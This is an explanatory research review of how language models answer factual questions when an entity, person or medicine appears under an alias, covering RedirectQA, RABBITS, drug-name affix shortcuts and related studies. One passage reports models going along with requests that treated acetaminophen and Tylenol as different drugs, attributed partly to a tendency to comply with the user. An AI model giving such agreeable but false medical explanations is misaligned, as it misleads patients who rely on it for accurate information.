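The facts come from Wikidata, a database of factual triples linked to Wikipedia, and cover 16 relations, such as occupation, birthplace and sport. The researchers left out entities that share a canonical name with another entity, and facts whose subject or object had no page views in 2024. The final dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of a canonical name and an alias. The counts by type in the table add up to slightly more because some aliases belong to two types. Most facts have only one alias, so a few facts with many aliases can't dominate the results as they could in the pilot.

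The researchers also trimmed the most common categories, such as titles without accents, to about 1,000 pairs each. An overall score on RedirectQA therefore reflects their chosen mix of categories, which probably differs from the mix in questions people type into a chatbot.

Every question has two wordings, one from PopQA and a paraphrase by GPT-4o, for a total of 61,120 questions. A record from an early version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, has the question "In what city was Jose Alvaro Morais born?" The canonical name is "José Álvaro Morais", and the accepted answers are "Coimbra" and "Coimbra Municipality".

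Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models:

- Pythia at 410M, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B parameters;
- open-sci-ref, a family of small research models, at 0.4B and 1.7B;
- OLMo 2 at 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B, in each case before its final phase of training;
- Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, Qwen 3 30B-A3B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini.

The first ten models have public training text, which the researchers needed to count names. Before each question, a model saw 15 solved examples, one from each of the other relations, all using canonical names.

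### Which aliases lose the most answers

Answers were most consistent across spelling variants and least consistent across alternative names and abbreviations, with typical errors generally in between. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones in several families, but there were exceptions. GPT-4o-mini was also inconsistent.

The same team gave percentages for each type in a Japanese-language paper on the first version of the dataset, *Wikipediaリダイレクト情報を活用したエンティティベース質問応答データセットの構築* (西田, 志子田 and colleagues, 2025). It covers only Pythia-12B, with 10,401 facts and one wording of each question. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

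| Type | Alias pairs | Retention | Right under alias when wrong under canonical name | Agreement of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | 7,104 | 84.2% | 5.8% | 90.0% |
| Typical errors | 705 | 71.3% | 4.0% | 89.6% |
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 4,731 | 68.6% | 5.9% | 88.0% |
| All | 12,468 | 79.8% | 5.8% | 89.2% |

Agreement is almost the same for all three types, because Pythia-12B got most of these questions wrong under both names. Retention differs more, since the model lost 16% of its right answers when the spelling varied and 31% when the name was an alternative or an abbreviation.

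The gap between spelling variants and the other two types is too large to be chance, but typical errors and alternative names may differ only by chance. Only 181 of the pairs with typical errors had a right answer under the canonical name, so the margin of error on the 71.3% for typical errors is about 7 percentage points either way.

The many easy spelling variants in this version raised overall retention considerably, to 79.8%. If the three types appeared in the same proportions as in the 2026 dataset, the same rates would give about 74%. In the 2026 pilot, which used PopQA's facts, the same model retained only 60.3%.

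A typical misspelling is "Karl Pavano", for the baseball player Carl Pavano. That one wrong letter changed Pythia-12B's answer from baseball to ice hockey. Such small errors do more damage than a missing accent or a different capital letter, which is a little surprising. One possible reason is that published text contains many names without their accents but relatively few misspelled ones, so the model has seen fewer misspellings in training.

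Among alternative names and abbreviations, initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard for the 13 models. Long forms, which usually contain the familiar name, were easier. Pythia-12B called Kevin Kiermaier a baseball player under both that name and "Kevin James Kiermaier". An abbreviation may keep almost none of the familiar name. When the video game *Neverwinter Nights 2: Mysteries of Westgate* became "NWN2:MOW", the model changed its answer for the genre from role-playing game to action.

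### When the alias works better

George Clanton is a musician who has also performed as Mirror Kisses. His article is titled "George Clanton", which the researchers judged to be the better-known name. Pythia-12B gave his occupation as "boxer" under that name and "singer" under "Mirror Kisses".

In the first version of RedirectQA, the model answered correctly with an alias in 5.8% of the questions that it got wrong under the canonical name. Of the 3,904 aliases that produced a right answer, 471 (12%) belonged to facts that the model got wrong under the canonical name. A test with only canonical names would count these facts as unknown to the model.

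Some of them may be lucky guesses. Unlike "George Clanton", "Mirror Kisses" sounds like a musical act, so a model that had never seen the name could still answer "singer".

Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) made practical use of the same effect in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*. They extracted facts from a version of GPT-3 by asking about each subject under several names and pooling the answers, because a model may complete a fact more easily under one name than under another. They got the extra names from the model itself by having it complete sentences such as "Alan Turing is also known as".

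### Counting names in the training text

A model might do badly with an alias because the alias is rare in its training text, or because that text contains little about the entity under any name. Nishida and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by counting names in the training text of the ten open models.

They used DBpedia Spotlight, a program that finds names in text and matches each one to a Wikipedia article. The entity frequency is the number of times the program found the entity under any name, and the name frequency is the number of times it found the entity under the exact name in the question. If a text mentions *The New York Times* 900 times in full and 100 times as "NYT", the entity frequency is 1,000 and the name frequency of "NYT" is 100.

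Pythia-12B's accuracy had a correlation of 0.218 with the logarithm of entity frequency and 0.183 with the logarithm of name frequency. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because entities that come up often tend to have names that come up often, so either correlation could be due to the other frequency.

A partial correlation removes this overlap. To calculate it for entity frequency, one predicts both entity frequency and accuracy from name frequency with a straight line, and then correlates what the two predictions missed. Roughly, the result shows whether a model does better on entities with more mentions when the names in the questions are equally common. With E for entity frequency, N for name frequency and A for accuracy, the formula is

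ρ(E, A | N) = (r_EA − r_EN × r_NA) / √((1 − r_EN²)(1 − r_NA²))

where each r is an ordinary correlation. The published results imply that r_EN is about 0.56 for Pythia-12B. This gives (0.218 − 0.56 × 0.183) / √((1 − 0.56²)(1 − 0.183²)), or 0.142. The table has the partial correlations for this model and for the largest OLMo 2.

| Names in the questions | Pythia-12B, entity | Pythia-12B, name | OLMo 2 32B, entity | OLMo 2 32B, name |
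|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.142 | 0.074 | 0.064 | 0.083 |
| Canonical only | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| Aliases only | 0.146 | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

The partial correlation for the entity was positive and statistically significant for all ten models, with canonical names and with aliases. This is evidence against the idea that models store facts wholly separately under each name. If they did, training on text about "David Guetta" would not help a model answer questions about "Jack Back". Only the frequency of "Jack Back" would matter, and the partial correlation for the entity should be close to zero.

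An alias's own frequency usually mattered as well as the entity's, which is evidence against complete sharing. In the two largest OLMo 2 models, the alias's frequency mattered slightly more. For canonical names, the name's frequency added almost nothing, perhaps because most mentions of an entity use its canonical name, so the two counts are nearly the same.

All of these effects are small. Entity frequency accounts for about 2% (0.142²) of the variation in Pythia-12B's accuracy that name frequency does not explain.

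Correlations can't establish how a model stores facts. DBpedia Spotlight makes mistakes and may well miss obscure aliases more often than famous names. If the count for an alias is unreliable, the count for its entity can act as a second, indirect measure of how common the alias is. Entity frequency would then have a positive partial correlation even if the model stored facts separately for each name.

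The counts also don't reflect what the text says about the entity. The model learns the fact directly under the alias from a passage that calls Guetta "Jack Back" and mentions his work as a DJ, and there may be more such passages about famous people. Famous people's occupations may also be easier to guess.

Finally, the researchers had to leave out names that the program never found. This left only 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations of a fact and a name for the Pythia models, or 14%, so the rarest aliases are missing from the analysis. The researchers also checked whether the very rare aliases that remained were driving the result. When they kept only aliases that occurred more than ten times, Pythia-12B's partial correlation was 0.165 for the entity and 0.053 for the name, and the second was no longer statistically significant. Stronger evidence would require experiments that control which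 facts a model reads under which name.

### Asking the model whether two names co-refer

If Pythia-12B lost answers because it did not know that two names refer to the same thing, it should lose the fewest answers with the kinds of alias it recognises best. The yes-or-no test, in which it averaged 52.2% accuracy on true and false pairs, allows a rough check. The retention figures in this table come from the first version of RedirectQA, so their aliases differ from those in the yes-or-no test.

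| Type | True pairs accepted | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 38.6% | 68.6% |
| Typical errors | 21.2% | 71.3% |
| Spelling variants | 30.5% | 84.2% |

The type with the most accepted pairs has the lowest retention. Pythia-12B rejected most true spelling variants when asked about them, but its factual answers usually stayed the same when those variants were used.

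The test itself may explain part of this mismatch. It had two false pairs for every true one, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 67%, better than Pythia-12B's 58.5%. Some of the false pairs with an altered letter are also debatable. If "Stan Covaleski" is a misspelling of "Stan Coveleski", then a version with another random letter changed arguably is too, and "yes" would be a fair answer. Pythia-12B is also a plain text predictor that wasn't trained to answer questions, so a newer chatbot might do much better on the same pairs.

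### A study in which the subject's name hardly mattered

Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, mainly studied grammar, but they also found no significant effect from how a prompt named its subject. MLAMA, a set of factual prompts in 53 languages, is often ungrammatical because it combines translated sentence patterns with separately translated names. In Russian, for example, it uses a masculine verb for the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya.

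The researchers instead used Google Translate to translate whole sentences and tested Llama-2-7B on both versions. In Russian, the model ranked the right answer first for 58.6% of facts with the whole-sentence translations, up from 51.2%.

Google Translate had also changed some of the names. Russian Wikidata lists Tolstoy as "Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich", but the translations used the more natural "Lev Nikolaevich Tolstoi". Scores rose by only 1 to 6 percentage points with the natural order, depending on the relation. When Wikidata had a translated title for a film or book, keeping the English title instead seemed to help in Czech and Croatian and to hurt in Ukrainian.

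The design of the study could explain most of the difference from RedirectQA. Putting the same words in a different order is a mild change, closer to a spelling variant than to a pseudonym, and spelling variants did little harm in RedirectQA either. Llama-2-7B also had an easier task than the models in RedirectQA, which have to produce the answer themselves. It only had to rank the right answer above up to 50 others of the same kind, and a weak association with the name may be enough for that.

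The scores are also averages, so gains on some facts can hide losses on others. Besides changing names, Google Translate sometimes added clarifications, for instance that a title belongs to a film, and Semenov and Sennrich thought these additions mattered more than the names. They did not test every alias of a subject because this would have taken too much computing.

A 6-point improvement is also not obviously negligible when translating the whole sentence gained 7. The study is reasonable evidence that word order in a personal name has little effect on Llama-2-7B's answers when it chooses from a list. It provides little evidence about birth names, pseudonyms or initialisms. Running RedirectQA's aliases through both scoring methods on one model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

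### Names in another language

A name in another language is also an alias. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, asked 12 models about 2,619 facts in 17 languages, then repeated the questions with only the subject's name changed to English. For instance, a Japanese question about the capital of フランス became a Japanese question about the capital of "France", and the model still had to answer in Japanese.

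Another version of the test keeps the original name and adds the English one in brackets. The table gives average accuracy for the largest model in each family.

| Model | Original name | English name instead | Both names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 75% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 75% | 76% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 65% | 68% | 69% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43% | 54% | 56% |

OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English text, gained by far the most. The facts it gained were probably already in its weights, but the local name was not enough for the model to retrieve them. Gains were also larger for languages in non-Latin scripts, where the local name shares no letters with the English one.

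The models trained on many languages gained less, and among these the larger ones gained least. Bigger models seem to handle foreign names better without help. When the English name replaced the original, the accuracy of the smallest OLMo 2, with 1B parameters, barely improved, from 27% to 28%, perhaps because a better-known name is of little use if the model hasn't learned the fact. Its answers also became less consistent between languages.

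### Aliases that also name something else

"Boeing" can refer to William E. Boeing, who founded the aircraft company, but it refers to the company in far more text. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 49 names that can refer to a company or to something else, such as a person, a fruit or a mythical figure. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

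All six models could describe both meanings of every name when told which one to describe. The researchers then asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a date of birth, and checked whether the model had picked that meaning, regardless of whether the date was right. A separate task showed which meaning each model tended to choose when the prompt favoured neither.

| Prompt | Preferred meaning | Other meaning |
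|---|---|---|
| Property and name, such as "date of birth for Boeing" | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| Property, type and name, such as "date of birth for person Boeing" | 99.0% | 85.1% |

When asked for Boeing's date of birth, none of the six models took the name to mean the founder. Mixtral, a 2023 model, still answered that Boeing was a corporation even when the prompt called him a person. For "Tesla" and "Disney", the models tended to choose the person, who is more popular on Wikipedia than the company in both cases.

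A name-swapping test would count a wrong answer of this kind as a lost fact, even if the model has learned that "Boeing" can mean the founder.

RedirectQA includes nearly 1,000 surnames, about 400 given names and 800 initialisms. Nishida and colleagues removed a name only if it exactly matched another entity's label, so the remaining surnames and initials can have other common meanings. Ambiguity may therefore explain part of the low score for alternative names and abbreviations. Adding the entity's type to the question, as in "the newspaper NYT", would help to show how much.

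### Models released in 2026

The newest models in these alias tests date from 2025. The closest evidence on later models comes from Wang and Song (2026), *When the Text Is Silent*. In October 2026 they gave three models the names of 995 famous people, along with versions that differed by one character, and asked whom each name referred to.

| Model | Recognised the correct name | Linked the altered name to the right person | Claimed to know an invented name |
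|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 66.0% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 95.3% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 79.2% | 14.5% |

These figures are far above the 21% of typical errors that Pythia-12B accepted, although the people were much more famous and the questions were different. The models also differ in how readily they claim to know a name. Claude Sonnet 5.5 linked the fewest altered names and made the fewest false claims, so its lower score is probably due partly to caution.

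Recognising a misspelled name is easier than giving the right facts under a pseudonym. Wang and Song did not test the second, but another of their experiments comes a little closer. They gave the models short texts that mentioned a name and nothing about the person's work, and told them to label the occupation only if the text supported it. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's real occupation in 17.0% of cases under the correct name and in about 1% under an altered one, although it had linked most of the altered names to the right person when it saw them alone. The correct label was "cannot determine" under both names, and someone whose name differs by one letter from a celebrity's may be someone else, so the drop is not a loss of knowledge in the sense of retention.

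## Tests that swap the names of medicines

Most medicines have a generic name for the active substance and one or more brand names owned by manufacturers. Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, and Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. Patients often use the brand name, but medical exam questions nearly always use the generic one, so a high score shows what a model knows about drugs under the names that doctors use.

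Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, tested whether models' scores on biomedical exam questions hold up when brand names replace generic drug names. They ran the resulting dataset, RABBITS, on 23 models in June 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Putting brand names into exam questions

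The questions come from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, and MedMCQA, which draws on Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. Each question has four options.

The researchers took 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, a US catalogue of drug names, and had a program swap them. Two physicians who read the results found several kinds of mistake:

- a brand name for one drug replaced half of a combination, turning "trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole" into "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole";
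- a brand of cream or ointment replaced a drug that the patient was receiving through a vein;
- some of the brands were for animals;
- substances such as insulin and caffeine, which also occur in the body or in food, became branded products.

The researchers then shortened the list, and a physician chose one brand for each of 525 generic names. After a second round of swaps, two physicians removed the questions that still had errors or ambiguities, leaving 378 from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. This review matters for brands like Revatio and Viagra, which both contain sildenafil but have different approved uses.

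The program replaced 1,442 generic names with brand names, about two per question. It found only 29 brand names to replace with generic ones, so the researchers reported results only for changes from generic to brand.

### How much the scores fell

Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models, and the average change was a drop of 3.9 percentage points. Llama-3-70B, one of the best open models of the time, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. These figures average the two sets of questions, which gave rather different results.

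| Model | MedMCQA, generic | MedMCQA, brand | MedQA, generic | MedQA, brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 86.5% | 90.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.5% | 79.9% | 85.7% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.2% | 66.7% | 75.1% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.9% | 71.6% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 72.4% | 60.3% | 58.5% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 68.1% | 73.9% | 70.6% | 73.0% |

On MedMCQA, Llama-3-70B got 272 of 348 questions right with generic names and 232 with brand names, a net loss of 40. The swap may also have turned some wrong answers right, so the model's retention (the share of its right answers that stayed right) was at most 232/272, or 85%. The net loss is statistically significant however many results changed, because even if all 348 had, McNemar's statistic would be 40²/348, or 4.6, above the threshold of 3.84. On MedQA the net loss was only 9 questions, which could be chance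 if the result changed on more than about 21.

Some of the scores for commercial models look odd. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 97.3% with generic names, well above the stronger GPT-4 (92.0%) and GPT-4o (90.4%). Gemini 1.5 Flash also beat the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro by almost 10 points. Leaked exam questions or a scoring fault could have produced these results, and in either case the small drops for these models are weak evidence that they handled brand names well.

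### Models knew most of the pairs

A model that has never learned that Advil is ibuprofen would get more questions wrong when one name replaces the other. To check whether the models knew such pairs, Gallifant and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions on matching brand names to generic names and the reverse. The larger open models and the proprietary models got more than 97% right.

This rules out ignorance of the pairs as the main cause of the larger drops, though it may have contributed to the smaller ones. With two swapped names per question, a model that doesn't know 3% of the pairs could meet an unfamiliar brand in about 6% of questions. Many of those names would be in wrong options or barely affect the answer, so accuracy should fall by less than 6 points. However, picking the right match from a list is easier than recalling it while working on a different problem.

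Some of the same researchers later found a clearer case of models failing to use a link they had learned. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models 50 requests that treated a drug's two names as different drugs, such as asking them to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50, and Llama-3-8B complied with 47. Llama-3-70B refused 21, the most of any model tested.

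All five models could match the names almost perfectly. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and gave them a cue to recall the facts about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 of the 50 requests and explained that the two names meant the same drug. The models had learned the link between the names, but an ordinary request was not enough to make them use it. Permission to refuse, without the cue, raised refusals by GPT-4 and GPT-4o to more than 60%, so part of the problem was probably a tendency to go along with the user. Exam questions don't create that pressure to comply, so this experiment explains only part of what might go wrong in RABBITS.

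### Did leaked exam questions cause the drop?

Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the models had partly memorised the exams. They searched Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens of training text, for runs of eight tokens from the questions. By this measure, 99.2% of the MedQA test questions had leaked into the collection, compared with 34.1% for MedMCQA.

Swapping drug names lowered average accuracy across the 23 models by 2.4 points on MedQA, the more exposed exam, and by 5.4 points on MedMCQA. If models recalled answers by recognising the exact wording of a question, the drop should have been larger on MedQA.

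The researchers instead propose that MedQA scores fell less because those questions had leaked, presumably because a model that has memorised a long question can still recognise it after a word or two changes. That is plausible, but it means that leaks reduced the effect of the swap. Leaks could then explain why the drop on MedQA was small, but not why MedMCQA scores fell. The average drop of 3.9 points would also understate how much brand names lower scores on questions that a model has never seen.

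As a check, they tested OLMo-1.7-7B, a model trained only on Dolma. Its MedQA score did not fall, while its MedMCQA score fell from 40.9% to 37.9%. This pattern fits their interpretation, but the model scored only 31.2% on MedQA, where guessing would give 25%. A model that had memorised nearly all the answers would have scored far higher, and swapping names can't lower a score much if the model is mostly guessing.

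Question style could also explain the difference. MedQA questions typically describe a patient at length, with symptoms and test results that point to the answer whatever the drug is called. MedMCQA questions are usually short, and the drug may be the only clue. Length also affects the measure of leaks, because a long question has more runs of eight tokens that could match unrelated text.

Better evidence for memorisation comes from versions of Llama 3 that other developers had trained further and that topped a public ranking of medical models.

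| Model | Generic names | Brand names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B, first further-trained version | 80% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B, second further-trained version | 85% | 70% |

Further training raised accuracy by 20 and 25 points with generic names but by only 13 and 17 points with brand names, so about a third of the improvement disappeared when the names changed. This suggests that some of what the models learned depended on the exam's wording. But the same gap could appear without any leak if the extra medical text used generic names.

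A direct test would compare leaked and unleaked questions within MedMCQA, using a model whose training text is public. The two groups would have the same style, so a difference in how much accuracy drops when the names are swapped would be easier to attribute to the leaks.

### Brand names are rarer in training text

A simpler explanation is that models have seen brand names less often. In Dolma, the median generic name occurs 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. The means are much closer, at about 564,000 and 234,000, because a few brand names are extremely common. In the Pile, which was used to train the Pythia models in the previous section, the median is 28,074 for generic names and 19 for brand names.

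This fits Nishida and colleagues' finding that an alias's frequency usually affected accuracy, even after they accounted for the entity's frequency. A model's training data may mention a brand name often enough for the model to match it to the generic name, but not often enough for it to learn the drug's side effects under the brand name.

Brand names can also be harder for models that only check spelling. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* describes BERTDrug, a small specialised model. Adjusted for name length, its odds of a correct prediction were 12% lower for brand names than for generic names on one test set and 47% lower on another.

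### What the ending of a generic name gives away

Many generic names also contain a clue to what the drug does. The World Health Organization standardises many of the affixes, usually endings, that mark a class of drugs. Ampicillin and other penicillins end in "-cillin", and sildenafil shares "-afil" with drugs that act in the same way. Sildenafil's brand names, Viagra and Revatio, have no such ending. Replacing a generic name with a brand name for the same drug may therefore remove information from the question.

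Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name? Morphological Shortcuts by LLMs in Pharmacology*, measured how much models rely on these endings. They invented drug names, such as "dimicillin", by joining a made-up beginning, or stem, to a real ending. For comparison, they also made names in which both parts are invented, such as "dimiglimto". They did not test any brand names.

Ten models chose among four descriptions for each name: the class that the ending implies, two unrelated classes, and "non-existent drug". They also answered open questions, such as whether the drug is effective for a particular condition. In both tests, models accepted names with a real ending more readily than wholly invented ones. On multiple choice, this tendency was stronger in larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B and the Gemini models, than in models with 7 billion parameters. Some models treated "tablecillin"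 as a medicine.

Of 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real, 79% included information that belonged to an actual drug. Commonly, the model had treated the invented name as an alias or brand name of that drug. This is the reverse of the problem in RABBITS, where a model fails to use a real alias it has learned.

### Separating the ending from the whole name

A model could recognise a real drug by its ending, its stem or its full name. To separate these possibilities, Mo and colleagues tested each real name alongside versions with one or both parts replaced. The table uses the parts of their examples.

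| Version | Stem | Ending | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Real | Real | ampicillin |
| NR | Invented | Real | dimicillin |
| RN | Real | Invented | ampiglimto |
| NN | Invented | Invented | dimiglimto |

For each version they recorded p, the probability that the model gave to the correct description. The affix score is the share of the model's recognition of a drug that the ending produces on its own:

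Affix score = (p_NR − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

The denominator is the full difference between the real name and a meaningless one. The numerator is the difference that remains when only the ending is real. The stem score has p_RN in place of p_NR in the numerator. A third score, for the whole name, measures what appears only when the real stem and the real ending occur together:

Holistic score = (p_RR − p_NR − p_RN + p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

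The three scores add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the right description a probability of 0.90 for a real name, 0.70 with only the ending, 0.15 with only the stem and 0.10 with neither. The affix score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, so most of the recognition comes from the ending. The stem score is 0.06 and the holistic score is 0.19.

The researchers averaged each score over ten sets of invented parts. They assigned a drug to the part with the highest score if that score led by at least 0.1, and otherwise called the drug mixed. They put a drug in a separate "no signal" group if the model did not reliably distinguish its real name from a meaningless one. The table has the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 653 drugs.

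| What the answer depended on | Drugs, multiple choice | Correct, multiple choice | Drugs, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 384 | 20.6% | 334 |
| Ending | 120 | 74.2% | 80 |
| Whole name | 115 | 76.3% | 172 |
| Stem | 11 | 63.6% | 34 |
| Mixed | 23 | 78.3% | 33 |

On multiple-choice questions, the model did almost as well on drugs it recognised by their endings as on drugs it recognised by their whole names. The wrong options described unrelated drugs, so the drug's class was usually enough to identify the right answer. Answers to open questions about treating a condition depended more on the whole name.

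Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary from the institute that makes OLMo, describes the "no signal" group as drugs the model shows little sign of knowing. This is a reasonable interpretation for OLMo, but a drug can also fall into this group because the model accepts any name as a medicine. Meditron3-7B, a medical model, had 474 "no signal" drugs on open questions, mainly because it also treated meaningless names as real medicines.

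The ending of a drug's name can also mislead a model. OLMo attributed naphazoline's mechanism of action to antazoline, a different drug with the same ending. Antazoline's affix score was 2.27, and a score above 1 means the real ending had a stronger effect with an invented stem than with the drug's own stem.

The models seldom mentioned the ending when they explained their choices. For 70 drugs where the choice depended on the ending, OLMo chose the right description 56 times and cited the ending in only 3 of its explanations. Activation patching gave more direct evidence that affixes influence the choice. When the researchers copied the hidden state at the end of a name with a real affix into a run on a meaningless name, the model became more likely to choose the affix's class. The effect was strongest in roughly layers 2 to 10.

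### Could endings explain the RABBITS result?

The affix explanation can explain why a model in RABBITS may get a question wrong when a brand name replaces the generic one, even if the model knows that both refer to the same drug. The generic name indicates the drug's class directly, while the brand name requires an extra step. The explanation also fits the larger drop on MedMCQA, if short questions depend more on the drug's class than long patient descriptions do.

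OLMo relied on the endings of drug names most when the drugs were rare. In the multiple-choice test, the affix score had a rank correlation of −0.21 with how often the drug occurred in the training text, and −0.26 after adjusting for how well the model recognised the drug. Of the 653 drugs, 122 have full names that occur fewer than 100 times in the training text, and 37 have full names that never occur. Exam questions, however, are mostly about common drugs, which a model is more likely to know by their whole names.

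Researchers could settle whether name endings cause the drop in accuracy by calculating an affix score for each of the 525 generic names in RABBITS. If endings are responsible, accuracy should fall most for drugs with high scores, even among drugs whose brand names are equally common. Researchers could also add the drug's class to the question, as in "the penicillin" followed by the brand name. If that restored most of the lost accuracy, the missing ending would be a likely cause.

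### Chinese medicines with misleading names

The name of a traditional Chinese medicine can suggest the wrong ingredients. Xin Xue Pian, or "New Snow Tablets", contains no snow. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to list the ingredients of 220 formulations from China's official pharmacopoeia. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-R1-7B and five that specialise in Chinese or general medicine.

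All eight models were wrong about most of the formulations. They often took ingredients from a formulation's name. For Compound Danshen Tablets, GPT-3.5 Turbo would list only the herb danshen, though the tablets also contain other ingredients. Other models filled the list with common herbs. One specialised model, BianCang-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, included liquorice in 153 of its 220 answers, although only 55 of the formulations contain it.

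In a second test, the models had to confirm or reject lists of ingredients. Half of the lists were correct, and in the others the researchers had replaced half of the ingredients. Accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. It rose to 82% when the researchers gave a general Chinese version of Llama 3 8B the ten most relevant entries from the pharmacopoeia. The pharmacopoeia was also the source of the correct answers, so the remaining errors probably came from finding the wrong entries or misreading the right ones.

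Li and colleagues' results show models guessing from the words in a medicine's name, and such guesses would probably change under an alias with different words. However, the study did not compare two names for the same medicine, and its models were small or old even by 2025 standards. Asking about each formulation by a second name, or by a plain code, would show how many of the ingredients came from the name alone.

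### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published a retest of RABBITS on the strongest models of 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent test is part of *ColdDDI*, a benchmark for predicting whether two drugs interact. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the main names of drugs with synonyms and reported only a modest change in the scores.

The task differs too much from an exam to show that the problem has gone away. Without extra training, the open models were close to guessing, so changing a drug's name could not lower their accuracy much. Training on other interactions could teach them general patterns, such as that two drugs may interact if the same enzyme processes both. Some prompts supplied the drug's chemical structure or the enzymes it acts on, which stay the same under any name.

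Newer models have much more medical knowledge than those in RABBITS. *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Japan's licensing exam for pharmacists. Repeating the exam with brand names would be a useful test, because the models make so few errors with the original names that even a small drop in accuracy would be easy to see.

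Name confusion may also be a small part of what goes wrong in practice. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, review the records of 277 patients in England without access to reference sources. Failures to reason about the patient's circumstances outnumbered factual errors by about six to one. Even if unfamiliar drug names had caused every factual error, they would explain only about a seventh of the failures.

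### Patients get more brand names than clinicians

The name a model uses for a drug in its own answers also depends on who is asking. In *Curbside Chatbots*, a November 2026 audit, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues presented 19 mental health cases to 41 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. They wrote one version of each case as a clinician describing a patient, one as a caregiver describing a relative, and one as a patient. They then searched the 35,055 answers for the generic and best-known brand names of three drugs.

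| Drug (brand) | To clinicians | To caregivers | To patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13% | 31% | 37% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67% | 85% | 85% |

The percentages are based only on answers that mentioned the drug, and show the share that used its brand name, with or without the generic name. A third of the answers to patients and caregivers that mentioned lisdexamfetamine called it only "Vyvanse".

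The person's role may not be the only cause of the difference. In the 17 cases with a condition, the clinician's version always named the diagnosis, while the patient's version named it in only seven and described symptoms in the rest. All the requests came from US accounts, and three drugs are too few to represent medicines in general.

Flathers and colleagues are mainly concerned about advertising. A model that recommends "Vyvanse" promotes one manufacturer's product, whether because of marketing or an attempt to use familiar language. They expect companies to have a growing financial incentive to influence which products models recommend.

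A patient who has seen only "Vyvanse" may not recognise "lisdexamfetamine" on a pharmacy label or in a warning about side effects, and will probably use the brand name in the next question to the model. If the model gives both names, the patient can recognise either one, and the model can draw on the generic name in later answers. Medical exams give little indication of how well models answer follow-up questions that use brand names, since the exam questions in RABBITS originally contained about 50 generic names for every brand name.

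## How models represent an entity that has several names

The name counts from RedirectQA suggest that a model partly shares facts between an entity's names, but they don't show how. Nishida and colleagues write that finding out will require a closer look at the model's internal states. Other researchers have studied those states to learn how a model gets from a name's tokens to an entity, and whether two names for the same entity lead to similar states.

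### From tokens to an entity

When a name has several tokens, only the state of the last one can include information from all of them. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues added random noise to the subject of a sentence, then restored states from a clean run to see which ones brought back the right answer. Their results indicated that the model builds a representation of the subject at the last token of its name. In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues blocked attention between certain tokens and found that the model later passes the subject's attributes from that token to the end of the prompt.

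Mo and colleagues saw the same two stages in OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Patching had an early effect at the end of a drug's name, then its strongest effect at the last token of the prompt in later layers. They also found that, during training, OLMo learned to recognise a class of drugs from the ending of a name before it learned to recognise particular drugs by their whole names. A model that has rarely seen a name may therefore recognise only what kind of thing the name refers to.

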